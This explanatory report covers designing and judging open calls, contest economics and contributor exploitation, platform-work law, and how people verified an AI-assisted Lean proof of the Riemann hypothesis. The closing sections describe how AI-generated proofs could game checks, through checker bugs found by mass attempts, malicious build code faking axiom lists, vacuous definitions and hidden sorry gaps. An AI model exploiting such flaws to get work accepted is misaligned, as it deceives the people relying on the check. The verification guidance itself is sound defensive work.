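| Nipah virus glycoprotein G | 666 | 69 | 10% |
| EGFR | 284 | 20 | 7% |
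| GDF-8 | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| RBX1 | 245 | 9 | 4% |
| 15-PGDH | 106 | 1 | 1% |

Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, had its AI model Claude design proteins for 16 targets. Outside laboratories tested the designs without knowing how Claude had ranked them, and got usable results for 15 targets. Of the designs Claude ranked first, 49 per cent bound, compared with 28 per cent of all designs in the same rankings. Claude had relied mainly on computed scores, so these scores are useful for deciding what to test first. They were much worse at predicting failure. None of the 90 designs for one target worked, although their typical score was only slightly below that of designs for targets with many successes.

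Testing only the top of a ranking can also miss good designs. Just three of Claude's 90 designs for a protein called BBF-14 bound it, and they ranked 20th, 21st and 27th in their lists of 30. A laboratory that tested only the first ten on each list would have missed all three. *Crowdsourced Protein Design* reports that in Adaptyv's 2024 competition on EGFR, the laboratory tested 601 of more than 1,800 designs. The results don't show how many of the untested designs would have worked.

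An organiser with room for 100 laboratory tests could give 80 places to the highest-scoring designs and choose the other 20 at random from the rest. The random group would show roughly how much good work the score rejects. Bits to Binders tested everything, so its organisers could look for a better filter afterwards. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports that the filter they found would have nearly doubled the success rate. But they found it after seeing the results, so it may do less well on new designs.

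Laboratory results also need care. Shanehsazzadeh used two laboratories with different methods, and they agreed on 89 per cent of the designs that both measured, so a new record is worth testing again in another laboratory. A protein that works on cells in a dish may still fail in a patient. Dozic and Lareau (2026) write in *Crowdsourcing functional cell therapy binders from generative artificial intelligence* that nobody has yet established how well such small binders work as treatments.

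### What it means when experts disagree

An expert panel is the only option when a submission has no outcome to measure, or when only a few people know enough to judge it. A city choosing a memorial for a public square cannot test the designs in a laboratory, and a thousand untrained voters may not notice that one design would collapse. Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that expert review is slower and much more expensive than a check by ordinary workers. Organisers can limit the cost by having experts read only part of the work, or only the entries that pass a cheaper check.

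The judges should score the entries separately before they talk, because their disagreements contain information. Simple percentages can hide these disagreements. Suppose two judges each recommend 10 of 100 entries and have only two choices in common. They still agree on 84 entries, since both rejected 82. If they had picked at random, they would have agreed on 82 on average. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

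$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.84-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.11$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two protein laboratories reached 0.71, although their 89 per cent agreement looks only slightly better than the judges' 84 per cent.

Judges may disagree because they are careless or tired, because the criteria are vague, or because they value different things. To find out which, the organiser can slip a few entries in twice. A judge who gives the same entry 4 points on Monday and 8 on Thursday is inconsistent, and averaging the scores of more judges will help. If the judges are consistent but interpret "original" differently, a clearer definition should bring their scores closer together.

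If the judges still disagree after that, they probably want different things, and averaging their scores will hide this. Scores of 2, 2, 9 and 9 have the same average as 5, 5, 6 and 6, but in the first panel half the judges rate the entry highly and half rate it poorly. The organiser then has to decide whose preferences count, and should publish the split along with the result. Even complete agreement doesn't prove the judges right, because experts with the same training can share a mistake as easily as the workers who all mistook a cat for a lynx.

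### Choosing a substitute

An organiser can choose by working through these questions in order:

1. *Does each question have one right answer that most people can see?* Use two workers and a tie-breaker, and mix in questions with known answers. If the same people answer dozens of questions each, estimate their reliability as well.
2. *Can ordinary readers recognise a good result more easily than they can produce one?* Separate finding, fixing and approving, and make sure that nobody approves their own work.
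3. *Could somebody establish the truth by going to look?* Pay a person to do so, and make a false report cost more than the check.
4. *Is there a good test that is too expensive to run on everything?* Use a cheap score to choose most of the candidates and pick some at random.
5. *Does the result depend on rare knowledge or on what people value?* Appoint a panel, and plan its reading time before opening the call.

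The organiser should test any method on old cases with known outcomes before using it. Fifty cases are enough to detect a method that accepts a third of the bad work. If no such cases exist, nobody can say how often the method goes wrong.

Predictions about effects several decades away cannot be checked quickly, because a quick score is useful only if somebody has compared it with the real outcomes, which have not happened yet. A new theory may fit all the known facts and still lead nowhere, and this becomes clear only after other researchers have worked with it for years. With policy proposals, people often disagree about what would count as success, and a government cannot test several versions of a pension law on the whole country under identical conditions. Experts can find errors of fact and reasoning in all three kinds of work, but their approval does not establish that the work is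 right.

When no fast check exists, an open call mainly creates reading work for the organiser. If 2,000 people each send an essay and two readers each spend half an hour on every essay, the reading takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's full-time work. AI makes it easy to send many more essays. The organiser can reduce the reading by asking for one page first, and can make part of the work checkable by asking for calculations that a program can repeat or forecasts for the coming year. If nobody has time to read even the one-page versions, it is better to commission five essays from people whose earlier work the organiser knows.

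## How contributors come to be exploited, and how to prevent it

A fast check lets the organiser of an open call accept any number of attempts at almost no cost and pay for only one, which shifts the burden to the contributors. Contributors usually know this when they enter, and some of them gain from it, so it isn't obvious whether this is unfair to them.

### Unfair deals that help both sides

Taking advantage of someone counts as exploitation only if it is unfair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains. For example, nobody thinks it wrong for a chess player to attack a weak spot in an opponent's position. Some exploitation, such as slavery, leaves the victim worse off. Philosophers have paid more attention to cases where both sides gain, because it is harder to explain why those are wrong.

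For example, a seller might charge a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker agrees, and is much better off than if she had died of thirst but worse off than if she had paid a fair price. The question is then what a fair price would be.

Requiring an equal split of the gain gives the wrong answer in this example. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets about 99.9 per cent of the benefit, which would make her the exploiter. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed in 1996 that a fair price is what people would pay in a competitive market where neither side lacks information or acts under undue pressure. Critics reply that someone who pays extra for a sandwich after forgetting their lunch has no complaint, and that people may charge for what they know, as professors do. Wertheimer's standard is still useful to an organiser because it directs attention to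 what contributors don't know and how badly they need the money.

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that it is wrong to profit from people while their basic needs go unmet. On this view, a full-time job at starvation wages is clearly wrong. The view is harder to apply to one image label that costs a few cents, because it is hard to say what price for a single label would let the worker make a living. Other philosophers look for the unfairness in the social conditions that leave people with poor options. Benjamin Ferguson adds that people are exploiters only if they believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other person. On his account, an organiser surprised by a huge turnout might have an excuse in the first year, but not in the second, when they should have expected it.

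An organiser could also argue that nobody is obliged to hold a competition, so if contributors prefer an unfair one to none, holding it can't be worse than doing nothing. Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt that this argument works. It is even weaker for contests, because the hiker at least gets her water, while 99 out of 100 contestants may get nothing for their effort. The losers benefit only if the chance of winning was worth what they put in.

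### A $10,000 prize and 4,000 hours of work

Suppose a company offers $10,000 for the best solution to a scheduling problem, and 100 people each spend 40 hours on it. The winner earns $250 an hour and the other 99 earn nothing, so the company pays an average of $2.50 for each of the 4,000 hours worked.

A company that employs 100 people for a week has to pay all of them, so it hires only as many as it needs. An organiser who can check unpaid attempts almost for free doesn't have that reason to limit the number of contributors. In the earlier example of scores that average 50 points, going from 10 independent attempts to 100 raised the expected best score from 65 to 75. At one cent per check, the 90 extra attempts cost the organiser 90 cents. If each attempt takes 40 hours, contributors spend an extra 3,600 hours in total, and each one's chance of winning falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100.

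The economist Gordon Tullock studied how much people will spend on such a contest if each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. This fits automatic checks well. If all attempts are independent and equally promising, and the best one wins, then somebody who makes 3 per cent of the attempts has a 3 per cent chance. Let *V* be the prize, *x* what one entrant spends (including the value of their time), and *X* what all the others spend together. The entrant's expected profit is

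$$V\,\frac{x}{x+X} - x$$

Another dollar of effort stops paying for itself when *VX*/(*x* + *X*)² = 1. If all *n* entrants are alike, *X* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and each of them spends

$$x = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

With 100 entrants and a $10,000 prize, a rational entrant puts in $99 worth of work and roughly breaks even, since each entrant wins $100 on average. At $25 an hour, $99 is about four hours of work. The people who worked for 40 hours each put in $1,000 worth of time for a chance worth $100.

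Some may have enjoyed the work enough to make up the difference. Others may have misjudged the competition. With nine entrants the formula gives $988, or about 40 hours' work, so people who expected eight rivals and got 99 made a reasonable decision with bad information. Overconfidence has the same effect, because anyone who thinks they have a 10 per cent chance of winning will consider the 40 hours worthwhile, even though 100 entrants cannot all have that chance.

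The formula leaves out the organiser's gain. If the new schedule saves the company $1 million, the company keeps $990,000 after paying the prize, while 100 rational entrants together earn $100 more than their time was worth. Although this split looks very lopsided, the entrants received about the market rate on average, since the company would have paid $9,900 to hire people for the same 396 hours. By Wertheimer's standard, the size of the company's gain doesn't show that it exploited anyone, although entrants who dislike risk could fairly ask for more. The charge of exploitation is much stronger if the company knew that 100 people had registered and let each of them guess nine.

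### Contributors who pay for their own AI agents

AI agents make each attempt cheaper, but in Tullock's model of contests this doesn't reduce what entrants spend. Spending depends only on the prize and the number of entrants, so if an attempt costs a tenth as much, everyone makes ten times as many. The organiser gets the extra attempts at no extra cost.

Long and colleagues describe how contributors to the quantum-circuit project ECDSA.Fail kept their agents running in long loops. Some gave several competing designs the same starting budget and continued with the best. Others had extra agents watch what rivals published. If 100 contributors to such a project each spent $50 a day on AI models for eight weeks, each would pay $2,800, and together they would pay $280,000. Unlike volunteers who give only their free time, these contributors also spend money, and the companies that sell the models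 earn the same whoever wins.

The model also predicts that a contributor who pays half as much per attempt as their only rival will win two times out of three, even if their ideas are equally good. An organiser can reduce this advantage by giving every registered team the same computing allowance, though a limit on computing done at home is hard to enforce. Contributors can at least decide beforehand when to stop. In ECDSA.Fail, some contributors set checkpoints at which they redirected or ended a search that was making no progress.

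### Rejected answers that the organiser keeps

A requester on Amazon Mechanical Turk doesn't pay for rejected answers but has already seen them. For years the site's terms gave requesters ownership of the work as soon as the worker had done it. A dishonest requester could therefore reject good answers and use them anyway.

Honest requesters with a weak check can also refuse to pay for correct work. In the wildlife photograph example, Ana was probably right about eight or nine of the 11 pictures on which both other workers disagreed with her. A nature reserve that paid only for majority answers would have paid her for none of them.

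The best-known earnings study is *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* by Hara and colleagues (2018). They recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Only 4 per cent of workers earned more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage in the United States. The calculation included the time workers spent looking for tasks, doing tasks that requesters rejected, and working on tasks they never submitted. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but those who paid less posted far more work.

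In the same year, *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, by Berg and colleagues, reported a survey of 3,500 workers on five microtask sites for the International Labour Organization (ILO). Workers earned an average of $4.43 per hour of paid work, or $3.31 after counting the 20 unpaid minutes they spent on searching and similar chores for each paid hour. Almost nine in ten had had work rejected or payment refused, and only 12 per cent thought that all their rejections were justified. Workers are hardly neutral judges of this, but neither are the requesters who made the decision.

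These figures describe the late 2010s, so they are poor evidence of what online workers earn now. Unpaid time still matters in other platform work. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) reports that workers interviewed in several countries, most of whom found jobs through apps, spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay.

### Disputes over AI training data

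Much of the online work people now do for AI companies requires more expertise than labelling images. They write difficult questions, grade a model's answers and correct its reasoning. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys.

An advertised rate covers only the time the platform counts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert it calls Victoria, who worked for a leading AI laboratory through a middleman. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received nothing for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled at the same time. Victoria thought the client wanted enough workers competing that no task would ever sit idle. This is one anonymous worker's account, and the client may have had other reasons.

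Paying nothing for late work reduces a contributor's hourly pay. Suppose someone earns $50 for each task finished within an hour. Seven tasks take an hour each, while three take 75 minutes each and earn nothing. That person makes $350 for 10 hours and 45 minutes of work, or about $33 an hour instead of $50. If the client keeps and uses the three late answers, it also gets nearly four hours of skilled work for free.

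Lawsuits have accused companies of misclassifying workers as independent contractors, who generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or sick leave. In May 2025, a proposed class action in California made this claim against Surge AI, the company behind the DataAnnotation platform. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reports on another proposed class action, from July 2026. It alleges that a company misclassified thousands of college students and others while controlling their assignments, pay and methods.

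Other lawsuits concern contributors' data. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), at least seven class actions followed a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. They also accuse Mercor of using recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If it did train models on the interviews, most of the recordings would have come from people who got no work, since Bianet reports that Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants.

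### How somebody else ends up with the reward

A prize for the final record can go to the wrong person even when nobody breaks a rule. In the MATLAB contests, where reputation was at stake, taking first place with a tiny change to the leader's program was part of the fun. If the prize were $10,000, the best strategy might be to let others work for a week and submit a small improvement just before the deadline. In ECDSA.Fail, even a change that only searched for favourable tests would have won such a prize if it had come last.

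In the Netflix Prize, two teams tied on the hidden test, to the precision the rules used. The team that had submitted 20 minutes earlier got $1 million, and the other got nothing.

Some competitions also take rights to the work of everyone who enters. If 100 designers give a company ownership of their logos and only one is paid, the company can use the other 99 designs too, and their creators cannot sell them elsewhere. Netflix asked for less in its rules, which required a winner to grant it a non-exclusive licence and publish a description of the method. The winner could still license the method to others.

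Volunteers face a similar risk if the project changes hands. In the 1990s, music listeners typed the track lists of their CDs into a free database called CDDB, and many thought they were helping a public project. The business that grew out of it, later named Gracenote, began charging for commercial use, and Sony bought it in 2008 for $260 million.

People who wrote unpaid for the *Huffington Post* sued over a related complaint after AOL bought the site for $315 million in 2011. A judge dismissed their case the following year because they had known they would not be paid and had received the publicity they were promised. Their agreement settled the legal claim but not the moral one, since people can agree to terms that exploit them, as the hiker in the desert did.

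### The case for leaving contributors alone

Many contributors would not consider themselves exploited. In *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005), Lakhani and Wolf surveyed 684 programmers who worked on free and open-source software. The strongest motive was how creative they felt while working on the project. They also wanted intellectual stimulation, better programming skills and software that they needed themselves. People who get these things are rewarded for their work, and a rule that every contribution must earn a minimum wage would end most of these projects.

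The Equational Theories Project, which settled millions of questions in algebra, is a good example of collaboration without exploitation. Its founder, Terence Tao, said during the project that he was running it with no funding. The contributors got answers they were curious about and experience with proof assistants, and no organiser was selling their work.

The survey is weaker evidence for other projects. It reached people who were still contributing, so those who had felt cheated and left were less likely to be asked. We also can't learn much from programmers with other sources of income about workers who label images to pay the rent. Enjoying the work doesn't make low pay fair, either. A nurse who loves the job should still be paid, and an employer who pays less because of that love is taking advantage of it.

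The other benefits depend partly on the organiser. Contributors gain a reputation only if their names appear on the work, and they learn more if they can see why a submission failed. The defence is therefore strongest when contributors can easily leave, know the odds and share in whatever the project produces. It is weakest when a company makes money from people who need the income and cannot find out how it judges their work. Banning unpaid contributions would take away an option many people value, so changing the terms makes more sense.

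### Paying more of the people who helped

The simplest remedy is for the organiser to publish how many people have registered, how many are still active, and how many hours earlier contestants reported working. Someone who sees 99 rivals can then judge the odds and decide to stop after four hours.

Splitting the contest into two stages reduces wasted work further. Suppose the 100 people competing for the $10,000 prize first spend one hour each on a smaller version of the problem, and only the best ten then work for 40 hours. They work a total of 500 hours instead of 4,000, and if the ten share the prize money, average pay rises from $2.50 to $20 an hour. The organiser loses some of the benefit of many attempts, but a well-chosen first stage should keep most of the strong contestants.

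An organiser can also pay for each verified improvement. In the ruler competition, the schoolteacher shortened the record from 15 to 12, and the student's agent reached 11 by adapting the retired engineer's invalid ruler. Here are three ways to divide €400:

| Contributor | Everything to the final record | €100 per unit of length | €100 per unit, half shared with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolteacher | €0 | €300 | €300 |
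| Retired engineer | €0 | €0 | €50 |
| Student | €400 | €100 | €50 |

Paying per unit of improvement removes most of the reward for a tiny late change. It also makes the budget predictable, because the payments always add up to the price per unit times the total improvement, however many people share it. Sharing payment with the source rewards failed attempts that prove useful, but a contributor could name their own second account as the source. The organiser would have to compare the submissions to catch this.

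A fixed price per point can undervalue late work, when improvements are harder to find. ECDSA.Fail's score fell from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion by 26 July 2026, and a new division method later took it from 1.477 billion to 1.259 billion. If an organiser had set the rate so that the progress up to July earned $20,000, the new method would have earned about $470. An alternative is to pay for percentage improvements, using

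$$\text{payment} = r\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{old score}}{\text{new score}}\right)$$

where *r* is the rate. With *r* set to spend the same $20,000 up to July, the new method would have earned about $1,620. These payments also add up, so nobody gains by dividing one improvement into ten small ones.

Progress prizes are easier to run. Netflix paid $50,000 to the team that led after the first year, whose entry had taken more than 2,000 hours. That is at most $25 an hour for the best of thousands of teams, but the money came two years before the final prize. The team also had to publish its method, which helped its rivals.

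For microtasks, the fairest rule is that requesters pay for every answer they keep, whether or not they use it, as in Soylent. Requesters then need some protection, such as test questions early in the job, against people who send nonsense.

Contributors also need a way to appeal, because checkers reject some correct work. If an expert charges €10 to review an appeal and 10,000 people can appeal for free, the organiser could face a bill of €100,000. One solution is to rerun the check automatically and then ask for a small deposit, refunded if the appeal succeeds. The deposit should be low enough for the poorest contributors to afford, or the people with most at stake will be unable to appeal.

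Open licences let everyone, including contributors, keep using the published version of the work even if a company sells it, which many of these licences explicitly allow. The algebra project used the Apache 2.0 licence. Tao, who is not a lawyer, understood it to mean that contributors could not later withdraw what they had given. Contributors should know this before they start.

### Whose name goes on the result

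Credit may be the only reward in a volunteer project, and giving it takes the organiser almost no effort, but it is easy to get wrong. The algebra project's contributors discussed the problem online in October 2024 (Srinivas and Tao, 2024, *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming*). Tao first leaned towards publishing under the project's name and listing the participants elsewhere, as the Polymath projects had done with the invented author "D.H.J. Polymath".

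Mario Carneiro, who wrote the independent Lean checker described earlier, objected that the shared name had in practice drawn attention to the famous people in charge. He saw little difference between using it and giving contributors no credit. The online lists were also fragile, because the Polymath wiki had no permanent home. Tao added that many participants, himself included, could not count the Polymath papers in their universities' internal reviews. This does little harm to a famous professor, but a young researcher may need those papers to get a job.

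Tao then suggested an ordinary alphabetical list of authors, with an appendix showing who had done what, like film credits. Shreyas Srinivas, another contributor, had warned that an unusual system would be risky for young researchers, because hiring committees might not understand it. The published paper lists its authors alphabetically, which puts Matthew Bolan first and Tao near the end.

They also considered what to do if the project had to ban someone. Tao tentatively suggested removing that person's work if this was easy. Otherwise the project would keep the work, explain why, and name the person in the appendix as a former contributor. Nobody had been banned, so this was a good time to discuss it.

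ECDSA.Fail recorded credit as the work went along by publishing each accepted improvement with its source code, its contributor and the AI model the contributor said they had used. Such a record makes it possible to divide money later, but it leaves out people who suggested an idea in a chat or reported a useful failure, unless somebody adds them by hand.

### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives some paid contributors legal protection. It applies to services that use a website or app to organise individuals' paid work at a customer's request, and that use automated systems to monitor workers or help make decisions about them. The work can be entirely online and the company can be based anywhere, but the person must do the work in the EU.

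If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that they are an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Other rules also protect the self-employed. A platform must give written reasons when an automated system takes or supports a decision to refuse payment, and only a human may decide to close an account. A program that rejects paid microtasks seems to fall under these rules, so telling a worker only that their work failed the automatic check would probably not be a sufficient explanation.

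Applied to the arrangements in this section, the definitions suggest the following:

| Work | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Someone in Lisbon is paid to grade AI answers for a Californian platform that assigns tasks by software | Very likely |
| Someone in Nairobi does the same work for a German platform | No, because the work takes place outside the EU |
| A volunteer proves theorems for the algebra project | No, because there is no payment |
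| Someone in Paris enters a contest with a single prize | Unclear, but employee status is unlikely if contestants choose their own hours and methods |

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), although Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employee status. In late November, Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Until a country writes the directive into its law, workers there generally cannot use it to sue a private platform. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court can fine them. In 2025, Germany had to pay €34 million for being late with a directive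 on whistle-blowers.

Workers outside the EU may eventually benefit from a treaty the ILO adopted on 12 June 2026, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) says that Convention No. 193 covers data labelling and other online tasks and requires platforms to pay on time. The convention guarantees a minimum wage only to people in an employment relationship and asks governments to consider one for everyone else. Unlike the EU directive, it contains no presumption that platform workers are employees, as Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* points out.

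## Accepting a machine-checked proof written by AI

An organiser who divides a prize has to know who did the work, but someone who only wants to know whether a formal proof is correct does not. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A proof that passes a sound checker is correct even if its author is a fraud, a beginner or an AI model that tried thousands of wrong arguments first.

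Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that an AI model and a proof checker have little in common. The model is statistical and approximate, while the checker applies fixed rules literally. Using the checker to verify the model's proof is therefore less circular than it may sound.

Some mathematicians already insist on such a check. One, quoted on skybrian-links, received a 12-page PDF in July 2026 about a counterexample that an AI model had found. The mathematician refused to read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for all of it in Lean. Four hours later, another model had translated it. Unsorry, a project that takes proofs from unknown agents, also re-checks each one.

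The guarantee covers only the formal statement that the proof is about, and only if the checker really saw the whole proof. Someone who receives a Lean proof from a stranger therefore has five things to do:

1. *Read the statement.* Confirm that the formal theorem means what the author claims.
2. *List the axioms.* These are the assumptions that the proof takes for granted.
3. *Look for gaps.* A project can build without errors although part of the proof is missing.
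4. *Rebuild the proof in isolation.* Use a machine on which hostile code can do no harm.
5. *Export the proof and run independent checkers on the copy.*

In November 2026 mathematicians had to do all this for a proof that was far too long for anyone to read.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note. He said that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the *zeta function*, which turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a known estimate.

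According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of a conventional paper. The code is about seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and only one file contained any comments.

In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose the line of attack and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

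Anthropic sells Claude, and Mint (2026) reports that the announcement came just as the company was preparing its stock market debut. Readers would normally have good reason to be suspicious of a claim made in those circumstances. The company's motives don't matter for the theorem, because a kernel can check the proof, but they do matter for Alpöge's account of how much Claude contributed.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

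Suppose the ruler club wants a formal proof that no valid five-mark ruler is shorter than 11. A volunteer calls the marks *m*₁ to *m*₅ and defines a valid ruler as one where any two different pairs of marks have different distances:

$$|m_i-m_j| \ne |m_k-m_l| \quad\text{whenever}\quad (i,j)\ne(k,l),\; i\ne j,\; k\ne l$$

No ruler satisfies this formula, although it looks right. It treats (1, 2) and (2, 1) as different pairs, but the distance between the two marks is the same in either order. The theorem that every valid ruler has a length of at least 11 is therefore vacuously true, because there are no valid rulers. An AI agent can prove it in one line, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof. It would also accept a proof that every valid ruler has a length of at least 1,000.

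Requiring *i* < *j* and *k* < *l* fixes the definition, because each pair then counts once. The club could have found the mistake by testing the definition on 0, 1, 4, 9, 11, a ruler it knows to be valid. It could also have asked an agent to prove something absurd from the same definition.

*Did you prove it?*, a page of guidelines from the Lean community, describes cruder versions of the problem. Anybody can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean also lets users redefine the whole numbers, so a theorem can look like Fermat's Last Theorem but state something different.

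Alpöge avoided most of this danger by proving a statement that other people had written. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the earlier project that gave Mathlib a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

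Even so, something in 17 million lines of code could have changed what the name referred to. The Lean and Mathlib communities explained how they ruled this out in a joint statement on 21 November, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces. They wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could affect it. Two independent tools then compared that file with the theorem his library proves and found that the statements were identical. Anthropic had already called one of these tools, comparator, the standard validation tool when it announced an earlier result about the zeta function.

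The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who published a log of his own checks, compared five main theorems with their intended statements. Some of these theorems extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function. As unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes, the theorems do not cover the wider classes of L-functions for which mathematicians expect the same to be true.

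A comparison tool can only match one formal statement with another, so people still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the real problem. They may disagree, as they did over an OpenAI result about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had proved existence. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked that the about one million lines of Lean code corresponded to this part of the problem.

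The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that OpenAI proved "weak existence", which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, still called the proof a "very important milestone". A result can be a milestone without meeting the prize's terms, but people who read only that AI had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory would not have learned about the exclusion.

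### Axioms and missing pieces

Mathlib uses three standard axioms. The first, `propext`, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second, `Classical.choice`, allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third, `Quot.sound`, lets equivalent things count as the same object, as 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction.

Users can add their own axioms, including false ones. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean's `#print axioms` command would expose this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland found that Alpöge's five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

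An extra axiom can be acceptable if the author declares it. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to further relatives of the zeta function. Its Lean code takes three published theorems as axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check confirmed that the code builds and uses exactly the three extra axioms the company declared. The result remains conditional until someone confirms that each axiom matches the theorem it came from.

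A gap is usually a `sorry`, a word that Lean users write where a proof should go. A file from the American Institute of Mathematics states the Riemann hypothesis with Mathlib's definition and gives `sorry` as the whole proof. Lean compiles such a file with only a warning, which is convenient for people who plan to fill in the proof later. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that one `sorry` in a minor lemma lets Lean accept everything that depends on it. The gap still shows up in the list of axioms as `sorryAx`. The same post warns about `native_decide`, a command that hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler, which is a much larger program than the kernel.

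Parts of a project may also go unchecked because the build skips them. Someone who had earlier claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* that only one folder of the project builds, so the check would have missed any mistake elsewhere. Some proofs also need data that is missing. On the day he announced the Riemann proof, Alpöge also published a paper with Tristan Buckmaster on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. According to its repository, a numerical certificate the proof needs had yet to be released, so outsiders could not complete the check.

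### Rebuilding the proof and exporting it

Building a Lean project means running code that its author wrote. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023), a guide to checking a proof about error-correcting codes, warns that malicious code anywhere in the project can destroy files or make the verification unreliable. For example, the code could replace the command that lists a proof's axioms with one that always prints the three standard ones.

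The build should therefore run in a sandbox, with a fresh copy of Mathlib from its official source and the exact software versions the project specifies. Alpöge's library made this fairly simple because it depends directly only on Mathlib. The build still took 21 hours on a powerful rented server, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, but the joint statement reports that dozens of people had completed it by 21 November.

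Lean can then export the finished proof as a plain list of definitions, statements and logical steps. A checker reads this list without running any of the author's code, so a malicious author could get an invalid proof accepted only by exploiting a fault in the checker. The people who rebuilt Alpöge's library all produced the same export file, so they only need to check one copy.

### Why some checkers come with proofs of their own

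A fault in the checker is a more serious worry when the author is an AI system. If a system makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes, it may stumble on a bug that no human would have found, much as contributors to ECDSA.Fail found favourable tests. Several separately written programs therefore checked the proof:

| Checker | How it differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Part of Lean itself | Accepted the export |
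| lean4lean | Carneiro's independent checker | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Written in Rust | Accepted the export in 27 min 42 s |
| Tenet and tenet-jvm | Written in C# and Java | Accepted the proof |
| con-leche | Comes with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted the export in 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Comes with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted the export |

The times come from Sutherland's log. Five files initially exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps and passed after he raised it. This is not a concern, because a checker that runs out of steps accepts nothing. The result for the official kernel comes from the joint statement. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the full export was still unfinished on 22 November.

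Separately written checkers protect against bugs, but they all apply the same rules of logic. If those rules contained a contradiction, a proof could exploit it, and every correct checker would accept the result. To address this danger, con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that the checker cannot accept a false proof. Proofs of this kind usually interpret every object in the logic as a set and show that each rule leads from true statements only to other true statements. Anyone who accepts such a proof still relies on set theory, as nearly all mathematicians do, and on working computers.

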